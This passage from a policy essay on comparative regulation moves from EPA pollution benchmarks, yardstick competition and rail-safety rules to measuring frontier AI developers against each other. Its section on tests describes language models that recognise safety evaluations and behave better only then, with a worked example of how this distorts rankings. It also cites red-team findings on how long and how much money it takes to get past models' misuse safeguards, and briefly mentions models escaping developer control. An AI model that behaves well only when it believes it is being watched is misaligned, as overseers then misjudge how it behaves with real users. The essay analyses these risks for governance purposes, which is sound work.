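A limit of 214 is hard to describe as one that plants emitting 100 units have "achieved", and the method has repeatedly been challenged in court. In a 2013 case about sewage sludge incinerators, the D.C. Circuit told the EPA to explain the method better but left the limits in force, according to Justia's summary of *Nat'l Assoc. of Clean Water Agencies v. EPA, et al* (2013). The court accepted the EPA's explanation in 2016 but did not decide whether the method was suitable for small data sets.

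In *Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018), a case about brick and ceramics kilns, the D.C. Circuit allowed the EPA to calculate limits from as few as three test runs because the agency had explained why this was possible and what further checks it would make. But the EPA had also adjusted five calculated limits that it thought unreasonable, and the court sent these back because the agency had barely explained its choices. For two of the five, the EPA had replaced the best kiln's data with data from the second best.

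The court also struck down the EPA's decision to let each brick kiln choose whether to meet a mercury limit per ton of bricks, per hour or by concentration. A small kiln may emit little mercury per hour but a lot per ton. If each firm can choose the measure that suits it, a firm can avoid matching the best performers on any common measure.

In the brick case, comparing kilns also let the EPA set a stricter limit without knowing why some of them were so clean. The EPA had expected kilns with fabric filters to emit the fewest particles, and proposed to base the limit on them. Some kilns without such filters emitted fewer. The brick industry called this technically implausible but offered mainly speculation about the cause, and the court rejected its challenge.

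In 2016 and 2018 the court deferred to the EPA's interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so the method may be easier to challenge now.

### Eight steel mills with two owners

Two companies own all eight US steel mills covered by the EPA's standards for making steel from iron ore. In 2024 the EPA issued new limits for these mills, and it based some of the limits on the best performers. The D.C. Circuit's *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) describes several problems that emerged afterwards.

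One limit covered the smoke that a blast furnace releases when operators open a pressure valve. The EPA had used data only from openings with at least two hours' notice, when operators have time to reduce emissions, but applied the limit to every opening that operators initiate. Its data from the best mills were also incomplete, and further readings from one of those mills were higher. The EPA limited unplanned openings to the highest number that any of the five best mills had. But its counts left out valves connected to pollution controls, although the limit covered them.

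The EPA had also limited the visible dust from handling slag (furnace waste) to a level it thought mills could meet by following certain practices. It later received data showing that the readings it had used to set the limit understated the dust, and information that the practices might be ineffective and unsafe and might create more dust.

The EPA postponed the mills' deadlines from 2025 and 2026 to April 2027, and the court upheld the postponement in July 2026. The court ruled only on the deadlines, and challenges to the limits are on hold while the EPA reviews those limits.

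One mill's faulty data make up a fifth of the benchmark here, but would make up only a twelfth in a category of 100 mills. The steel companies know their own readings better than the EPA does, and have more reason to point out errors that make a limit too strict than errors that make it too lenient. Environmental groups can object that a limit is too lenient, as they did in this case, but they do not have the mills' data.

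The benchmark also has an effect only if the government applies it. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, argues in a court filing that President Trump has unlawfully exempted more than 180 facilities from such standards, including one of the country's two copper smelters. The law allows exemptions if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires them. The EPA also repealed its 2024 changes to the standards for coal- and oil-fired power plants (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026). Those changes included continuous emissions monitoring, which would have given the EPA far more data than occasional tests.

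### At least as safe as the old system

European transport regulation requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes this principle, known by its French initials as GAMAB ("globally at least as good").

"Globally" here means overall. Suppose an old railway system causes six deaths a decade in collisions and four in fires. A new system expected to cause three in collisions and six in fires would pass, because total deaths would fall from ten to nine, even though more people would die in fires.

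The European rule allows no increase in risk, so an operator cannot use it to justify becoming less safe because a rival has. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths, although several AI developers' policies include marginal-risk clauses that work in a similar way. They also warn that small increases in risk can accumulate. If each new system were 5% more dangerous than the last, ten replacements would raise the risk by 63%.

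But the rule also carries forward the old system's faults, and a new system has no record to prove that it is safer. It would have to run for 30 years without an accident before a regulator could be 95% confident that it averaged no more than one accident every ten years. In practice, the regulator has to compare the old system's record with engineers' predictions for the new one, which may be too optimistic.

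### When the yardstick rewards only low costs

A firm under a cost yardstick keeps whatever it saves, including what it saves by neglecting safety. Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, analysed this problem with hospitals in mind. A hospital on fixed payments may still invest in quality if better care attracts more patients.

Suppose a hospital receives £10,000 per patient, spends £9,000 and treats 1,000 patients, for a profit of £1 million. Better care would cost an extra £200 per patient. If it attracts 300 more patients, profit rises to £1.04 million, but if it attracts only 100, profit falls to £880,000. Tangerås concludes that hospitals probably invest too little in services such as mending broken legs, where demand hardly depends on quality. A factory has even less incentive to invest in its neighbours' safety, because they are not its customers.

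Tangerås proposes a bonus for hospitals whose costs are lower than other hospitals', with a larger bonus if an indicator of quality is also good. In his model, comparing firms leads to better quality than regulating each one separately, because the regulator can leave firms with less profit and spend part of the saving on quality. But the best policy in the model also accepts lower quality from less productive firms. He expects this to be controversial in health care, and it would be even harder to defend to people who live near an inefficient chemical plant.

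A quality bonus is also hard to design when accidents are rare. Suppose a firm can halve its accident rate by spending £1 million over five years, and the regulator pays a bonus for a clean record over those five years. If the rate falls from one accident in five years to one in ten, the chance of a clean record rises by 24 percentage points, so a bonus of £4.2 million makes the spending worthwhile. If it falls from one in 500 years to one in 1,000, the chance rises by only half a percentage point, and the bonus has to be about £200 million. Nearly every firm would collect that bonus, even without spending the money.

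Tangerås also discusses a result by Holmström and Milgrom that suggests a cheaper remedy. When an important task is hard to measure, weakening the rewards for easily measured tasks can be better. If a regulator gives a firm's own costs a 25% weight in its price, the firm keeps only 75p of each pound it saves by skipping maintenance. The weaker reward also gives the firm less reason to make harmless savings.

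The evidence from hospitals is less alarming than the theory. A survey that Tangerås cites found little direct evidence that Medicare's fixed payments had reduced the quality of care. But doctors and patients often notice poor care quickly, whereas a factory can neglect its safety equipment for years before anyone outside finds out.

### When comparison needs a fixed limit

A relative standard can raise safety when harm is frequent enough to measure and the worse firms can copy the better ones. Routine pollution often meets both conditions. The EPA can require dirty kilns to match clean ones without first determining exactly how dangerous each pollutant is.

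The EPA cannot tell whether the cleanest kilns are clean enough by comparing kilns with each other, so Congress added an absolute test. Within eight years of setting limits from the best performers, the EPA must set further standards if public health needs them to provide "an ample margin of safety". It must also do so if a pollutant may cause cancer and the most exposed person's added lifetime risk is still one in a million or more.

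Absolute standards also need evidence. The EPA based its limits on acid gases from brick kilns on health thresholds instead of the best performers, and the court rejected them in 2018. The EPA had concluded that the gases posed no cancer risk, though few studies had examined the question. Its own worst-case estimate of short-term exposure to one gas near some kilns was also twice the reference level for health effects. A regulator with evidence this weak can use a relative standard until it has better evidence, as long as it does not treat compliance as proof of safety.

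When a plant's first serious accident could kill thousands of people, the regulator needs to set a fixed limit before the plant opens rather than wait eight years for an absolute test. It should use comparison between firms only to demand more than that limit. The fixed limit also matters more when there are few firms, because the best performers may then be the whole industry.

A regulator can combine a fixed limit with comparison between firms by holding every firm to the strictest of the fixed limit, the safest firm's current level and the standard already in force. Suppose the fixed limit is a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and engineers estimate the risk at three firms as one in 2,000, one in 3,000 and one in 5,000. The standard is then one in 5,000, and it stays there even if the safest firm closes. If engineers later discover a design flaw that raises the risk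 at all three firms to one in 500, the regulator has grounds under the fixed limit to shut them all until they fix it. If the regulator only compared the firms with each other, none would be in breach, because all three would have the same risk.

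## What could be compared across frontier AI developers

To set standards for AI companies based on each other's results, a regulator would first have to decide which companies to compare. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis charted results for 16 developers in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, its page about Anthropic's strongest public model. Eight are American, seven are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French.

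Far fewer developers are near the top. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index of model capability in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, with scores of up to 58. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, and its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 a day later. No other developer had a model above 50. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of frontier systems, as those no more than a year behind the best, which would probably include Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies.

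Safety assessments also differ in which developers they cover. One group assessed 12 companies in 2025 and another assessed nine in 2026. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) appear in both assessments and on Artificial Analysis's list of 16.

With three developers, each has only two comparators, too few for a regulator to adjust for even one difference between them. If there are 16, each has 15 comparators, which was just enough to adjust for four differences in the earlier calculation for water companies. But that calculation assumed unexplained differences of around 10% between firms, and AI developers' results on the same safety test can differ a hundredfold.

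The 16 also have fewer than 16 independent owners. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents it chips. Alibaba has a large stake in the group behind InclusionAI, another of the 16. Nvidia has invested in several of the companies that buy its chips.

| How developers differ | Examples | Why it matters for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Google designs its own, while Anthropic rents much of its computing | Google's internal cost is not comparable with a market rent |
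| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | OpenAI keeps those of its leading models closed, while DeepSeek lets anyone download its models | Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded |
| Business model | Anthropic sells access to its models, Meta sells advertising and Nvidia sells chips | Safety staff and computing may serve several businesses |
| Country | The United States, China and France | Some safety practices reflect national rules more than company choices |
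| Disclosure | Some publish long test reports, others very little | A missing result may hide a good practice or a bad one |

### What developers promise

A regulator can most easily compare developers' safety frameworks, because they are public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took their criteria from practice in hazardous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they measured the frameworks against an absolute standard that is demanding for a young industry.

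Each criterion earned between 0% (the framework does not mention it) and 100%. A definite commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies.

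The median framework scored 18%. The table gives the results for six of the companies, and the last column averages the three groups other than governance.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Average of the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 16% |

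Anthropic leads only because of its governance score. Without that score, OpenAI would come first, and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, would fall from third to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The gap between the two leaders and most of the others does not depend on how much weight governance gets.

A regulator that set an upper-quartile benchmark from these 12 scores would require a score of about 22%. A company could meet it with a framework that does less than a quarter of what the researchers would expect in a hazardous industry.

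Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. It came to 54%, three times the median. Suppose one company scores 75% and 10% on two criteria and another scores 25% and 50%. Their averages are 42.5% and 37.5%, but the ceiling is 62.5%, the average of 75% and 50%. The ceiling is useful evidence that each commitment is feasible somewhere, although no company has shown that it can keep all of them at once. It also tends to rise as more companies are included, like any benchmark based on the best performer.

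The sample leaves out companies with no framework to score. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one but had not done so. If each were given a score of zero, the median would fall from 18% to 13.5%.

These scores measure written promises, which companies may not keep. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. A company with careful engineers and a vague document would score badly, and a company could quickly improve its score by copying paragraphs from its rivals. Promises can also change quickly. The researchers scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

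### An expert panel's grades

The newest broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. Seven experts graded nine companies against absolute standards, using evidence available by 3 June, including public documents, test results and survey answers. The 37 indicators cover what companies promise as well as what they do.

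Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. On the institute's scale, a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B– at 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B– by 0.04.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies highest on sharing information, with grades from B+ to D–, and lowest on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. The best grade on existential safety was a D+, and six companies got an F. A single overall grade would let a company make up for having no plan for controlling such AI by publishing more documents.

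The index reveals broken promises better than a framework score does, but it depends more on the graders' opinions. Each expert decides how to weight each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed. Between editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but some of that movement may come from changes in the indicators or the panel.

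The companies with the highest grades have also backed away from safety commitments together. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. If a regulator had based its requirements on the leading companies' promises, those requirements would have weakened too.

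### What the models do under test

Testers can compare outcomes more directly by putting the same questions to every model. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests of each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more mistakes.

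A rival has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But each company chose its own tests, and both had to agree to take part. Two companies that test each other every year might also learn to go easy on each other, as the students did in the collusion experiments.

Independent testers avoid some of these problems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) ran the same automated attacks on the safeguards of four developers' models. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way of getting dangerous help from each model. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 100, and FAR.AI found no such method for two of the models.

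The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that safeguards can also change quickly. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. They eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

For this kind of risk, a regulator should care more about the weakest developer than about the average, because an attacker blocked by one model can try another. Suppose it costs $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to get past three developers' safeguards, an average of $3,700. Doubling the highest figure raises the average to about $7,000, but the attacker still needs only $100. Raising the lowest figure to $1,000 brings the average only to $4,000, but the attacker then needs ten times as much.

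Open-weight models are the hardest case for such comparisons. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that they fared worst in a new comparison of how models behave as agents. Even a good result would mean less for an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it can retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

The choice of measure can also make the gap between developers look larger or smaller. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for 78 models, reports the chance that a safeguard fails in one attempt. On one of its misuse tests, the figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold difference. If an attacker could make 50 independent attempts, the figures would be about 51% and 95%, less than a twofold difference. A developer that closes suspicious accounts after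 a few attempts might be safer than either figure implies.

There is no standard for which measure to use. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model can sometimes tell from the wording of a task that it is being tested. Factory managers may also behave differently when an inspector is there, but the equipment that produces the emissions cannot detect the inspection. According to a report listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed, OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

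Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and behaves normally otherwise. The tester then finds

measured rate of bad behaviour = real rate × (1 – share of tests the model recognises)

Model A misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests, so it scores 2%. Model B misbehaves in 4% of real tasks and recognises 20% of tests, so it scores 3.2%. A regulator would rank A as safer, although it misbehaves two and a half times as often in real use.

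If both models recognised the same share of tests, their scores would be too low but would still rank them correctly. An absolute standard would be less reliable than a ranking in that case, since a model could pass a 3% limit while misbehaving 10% of the time. But developers build and train their models differently, so a regulator has little reason to expect the models to recognise tests equally often. A model can also appear to improve because it recognises more tests. If A had recognised only 20% of tests a year earlier, its score would have fallen from 8% to 2% with no change in how it treated real users.

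Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected a test, but a model may detect one without its reasoning showing it. A better check is to compare test results with records of ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test, but only the developer has those records. Brundage and colleagues argue that much of the necessary information is legitimately confidential, and propose giving independent auditors secure access to it. They add that a change to a model can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so auditors would have to check continuously.

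### A yardstick for guessing

Artificial Analysis also measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact, which shows what a simple comparison of three developers would look like. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a test of 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once. The guessing rate (the firm calls it the "hallucination rate") is

wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

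A model's rate falls when it answers "I don't know." Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose a regulator told each company to guess no more often than the average of the other two.

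| Company | Its own rate | Its target, using Gemini 4 Carbon | Its target, using Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59% | 30.5% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 35% | 31.5% |
| Google | 11% or 4% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

OpenAI would have to cut its rate roughly in half, while Google could let Carbon guess almost five times as often and still comply. Google would gain nothing from improving further, unlike the lowest-cost firm under Shleifer's rule.

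OpenAI's target also depends on which Google model the regulator picks, and would be either 30.5% or 27%. Neither choice is obviously right. Carbon is more capable, answering 58% of the questions correctly against Argon's 48%, but Google had released both models only to selected users when Artificial Analysis published these figures. The regulator would also have to choose an OpenAI model. GPT-6.2 Sol guessed at a rate of 55%, and using it would lower Google's target to 52.5%.

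The figures also come from different dates. Artificial Analysis published the Anthropic and Google results on 28 October and OpenAI's on 17 November. OpenAI's leading model in October, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%. With that rate, Google's target would have been 50% and Anthropic's 30.5% (using Carbon). OpenAI's new model guessed more, which loosened both rivals' targets by 4.5 percentage points in under three weeks. Anthropic's 50% was also becoming outdated, since the company released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

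Models can spend more or less computing on each answer, and these settings also differed. Artificial Analysis ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at "max" effort and the Gemini models at "high", which are the companies' own labels. At these settings, Claude Opus 5.5 produced about 173,000 tokens (word fragments) per task on Artificial Analysis's wider set of tasks, and Gemini 4 Carbon produced 123,000. A regulator could fix the amount of computing instead, but customers may not use the models that way.

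On a test of this size, chance would typically move Carbon's rate by less than one percentage point. How the rate is defined matters more. Suppose one model answers 50% of questions correctly and guesses on 40% of the rest, so it gets 20% of all questions wrong. Another answers 80% correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, so it gets only 12% wrong. The second model has the worse guessing rate but gives wrong answers less often. A company could also get a perfect rate by making its model refuse every question, so a regulator would have to set a target for correct answers as well.

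The comparison does show that Google has built capable models that guess far less than their rivals, so OpenAI or Anthropic would find it hard to argue that a rate of 50% is unavoidable. A regulator could then ask them to explain a rate that high without making 27% or 30.5% a legal limit.

### What a safeguard should cost

AI developers set their own prices and compete for customers, so a regulator has no revenue allowance to calculate and little need to push them to cut costs. It could use cost comparisons more narrowly, to check what similar companies pay for a safeguard that a developer says is too expensive.

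Safeguards cost developers money because filters use computing power, testers need salaries, and refusing harmless requests drives customers away. Anthropic has published unusually clear figures for its constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic described a newer version that added only about 1% to computing.

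For a company that spends $100 million a year on running its models, the filter's annual cost would fall from $23.7 million to about $1 million. A regulator relying on the earlier figure might have excused a rival from using such a filter, even though a much cheaper design would appear within months.

Even the 1% would not carry over directly to another company. Suppose a filter costs 50 cents per million tokens. It adds 5% to the cost of a model that costs $10 to run on those tokens, but 25% to the cost of a small model that costs $2, even though the filter is equally efficient in both cases. Fixed costs create a similar problem. A $20 million testing programme takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion and 20% at one with sales of $100 million.

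Safety costs measured in dollars would also depend on whether a company owns its chips. If Google charges its AI division less for computing than Anthropic pays in rent, the same filter would look cheaper at Google. A regulator could avoid this by comparing how much computing each company uses instead of what it pays.

Total spending on safety is even harder to compare. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team had never received that much. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

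Much research improves both a model's safety and its usefulness. A developer with a research budget of $1 billion might spend $50 million on safety only and another $150 million on work that serves both purposes. It could truthfully report a safety share of either 5% or 20%. If a regulator required companies to match their rivals' share, they could comply by relabelling research, as a water company can by recording repairs as investment. A high share is also not evidence of safety, because a company may spend a lot on methods that do not work.

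A safeguard that a rival already runs is stronger evidence that a developer can afford it. FAR.AI wrote a minimum standard using only defences that other developers had already deployed. If several companies run a defence while selling their models at similar prices, a competitor can't easily claim that the defence would ruin it. The argument is weaker if investors are covering the other companies' losses, or if those companies are much larger.

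Cost figures also go out of date much faster in AI than in water or electricity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance about sixfold each year. If the computing needed for a safeguard falls at the same rate, a figure that is t years old is too high by a factor of about 6^t.

| Age of the figure | How many times too high |
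|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 6.0 |

A testing programme that used $10 million of computing in September would need about $6.4 million in December. If one developer reported September's figure and another December's, the first would look nearly 60% more expensive even if the two were equally efficient. That is about six times the typical unexplained difference assumed earlier for water companies. The size of the correction is also uncertain, because if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the first developer would look about 30% more expensive. Salaries do not fall like this, so the regulator would have to correct computing and staff costs separately.

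Percentages go out of date more slowly, because a filter's share of the total stays the same if the filter and the main model become cheaper at the same rate. They can still change abruptly when somebody invents a better filter, as Anthropic's figures show. A regulator would therefore need every developer to report the computing used by each safeguard for the same month, and to update those figures several times a year. Ofwat's price controls last five years, and a sixfold annual improvement over that period would reduce the computing needed by a factor of nearly 7,800.

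## Holding AI developers to a standard set by their rivals

Several frontier AI developers already compare their safety measures with those of their rivals, mainly to decide when they may relax their own. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counted 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to some baseline. A marginal-risk clause uses a rival's model as the baseline and lets a developer relax its protections if the rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones.

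| Developer | Provision in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might lower the security around a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
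| Meta | Treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considered what help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools |

The count of six depends partly on whether Amazon's "existing tools" are read to include rivals' models. The first two provisions are the clearest, and both were fairly new. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, and OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025.

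### The 2026 versions

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under earlier versions, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

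It makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

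These promises can only raise Anthropic's standards, unlike its old clause. But the second one applies only if every relevant competitor has strong measures, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If each of four competitors independently has a 90% chance of having strong measures, there is only a 66% chance that all four do. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

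The promises may soon matter. Anthropic ties "highly capable" to a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company declared this threshold met because of what it expects from future models, although it did not think its newest released model had met it.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. A model meets one of the framework's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline does not change when a rival releases a dangerous model. But OpenAI also still uses its Preparedness Framework, which contains its marginal-risk clause. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company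 began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

The wording of these documents is a poor guide to what a developer will promise a year later. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### Why a careful developer might follow a careless one

A developer that strengthens its own safeguards bears the cost but gives the public little extra protection as long as attackers can switch to a rival's poorly protected model.

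Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to install protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would fall behind and could no longer do safety research on the most capable models or show others how to run them safely.

OpenAI also put conditions on its clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It promised to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. It would relax its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would keep them more protective than the rival's. If a developer could meet all these conditions, its reasoning would be sound, because the danger would already exist and the developer's own safeguard would do little to reduce it.

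These conditions are hard to meet. The developer has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. Developers struggle to establish how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025, it was still determining whether the model needed them.

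Outsiders with good access have also struggled to tell whether a developer has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an unredacted Anthropic risk report from August 2026. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the report's figures implied AI progress 1.97 times as fast as before, just short of the doubling that would cross the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A rival would see only the public version, from which Anthropic had removed information that could help other developers move faster.

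Harm can also grow with the number of users. Suppose a small developer has 10 million users and its model gives seriously harmful medical advice to five in every million, while a large one has 200 million users and a rate of one in a million. Together they harm 250 people. If the large developer lets its rate rise to four in a million, it is still more protective than its rival, but the number of people harmed rises to 850. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule this out, provided the company noticed the effect.

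Even the argument about attackers has gaps. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, may find it hard to switch, and may achieve more with two models than with either alone. The argument also doesn't cover a model that escapes its developer's control. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

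Small relaxations also accumulate across developers, even though each developer could truthfully describe its own contribution as small.

Developers sometimes hold back even when their rivals don't. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. This is evidence that a leading company can hold back to some extent while its rivals carry on, but it is weaker evidence that a company in fourth place could do the same.

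### Relative standards in law

Governments have borrowed from the developers' own frameworks. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for them to evaluate models with methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. One better method can therefore raise the standard before most developers have adopted it.

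The code also lets a developer do less evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must generally have been through a full risk assessment, and the developer must know its capabilities and safeguards well. A rival's closed model would rarely qualify, because outsiders know too little about it. Under a marginal-risk clause, by contrast, a developer compares its model with a rival's because the rival's is poorly protected.

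The EU code is more lenient about security, meaning the protection of a model's weights from theft. Williams and colleagues note that the code apparently lets developers compare their models with open-weight ones. That makes sense, since a thief gains little from stealing a model less capable than one anybody can download. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the EU permits such comparisons for other protections.

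California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act also refers to industry best practices. These are weak relative standards because a consensus changes only when most of the industry does, and a Californian developer can comply by describing an approach that falls well short of the best.

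American negligence law is potentially stricter. Courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, and treat common practice as evidence of this but not as a complete defence. The classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned two tugs that lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The crews would have heard a weather warning by radio, but most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices that are available. He was ruling on whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts apply his reasoning to negligence in general.

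Under this rule, if five AI developers all omitted a cheap and effective filter, none could excuse its omission by pointing to the others. A developer would be in an even weaker position if a rival already used the filter, because the rival's use would show that the filter was available.

Williams and colleagues explain that relaxing a protection may be riskier in court than never having had it, because a developer that installs a safeguard shows that it foresaw the harm. They compare the marginal-risk argument to a defence that owners of asbestos mines might use. Suppose a man worked at five mines, each with a different owner, and exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

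Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with it. Both also think liability is not enough on its own. Courts usually act after the harm is done, and a developer can lose no more than it owns.

### What rivals may agree

Developers could avoid undercutting each other by agreeing on a common standard, and many of their staff want help doing so. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that became necessary.

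The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Developers that agree to share incident reports or test each other's models have a reasonable chance of prevailing under the second approach. An agreement to pause is much riskier because it looks like an agreement to restrict output.

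The legal risk therefore depends on who decides on the pause. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when tests find dangerous capabilities:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Do they have to agree with each other? |
|---|---|---|
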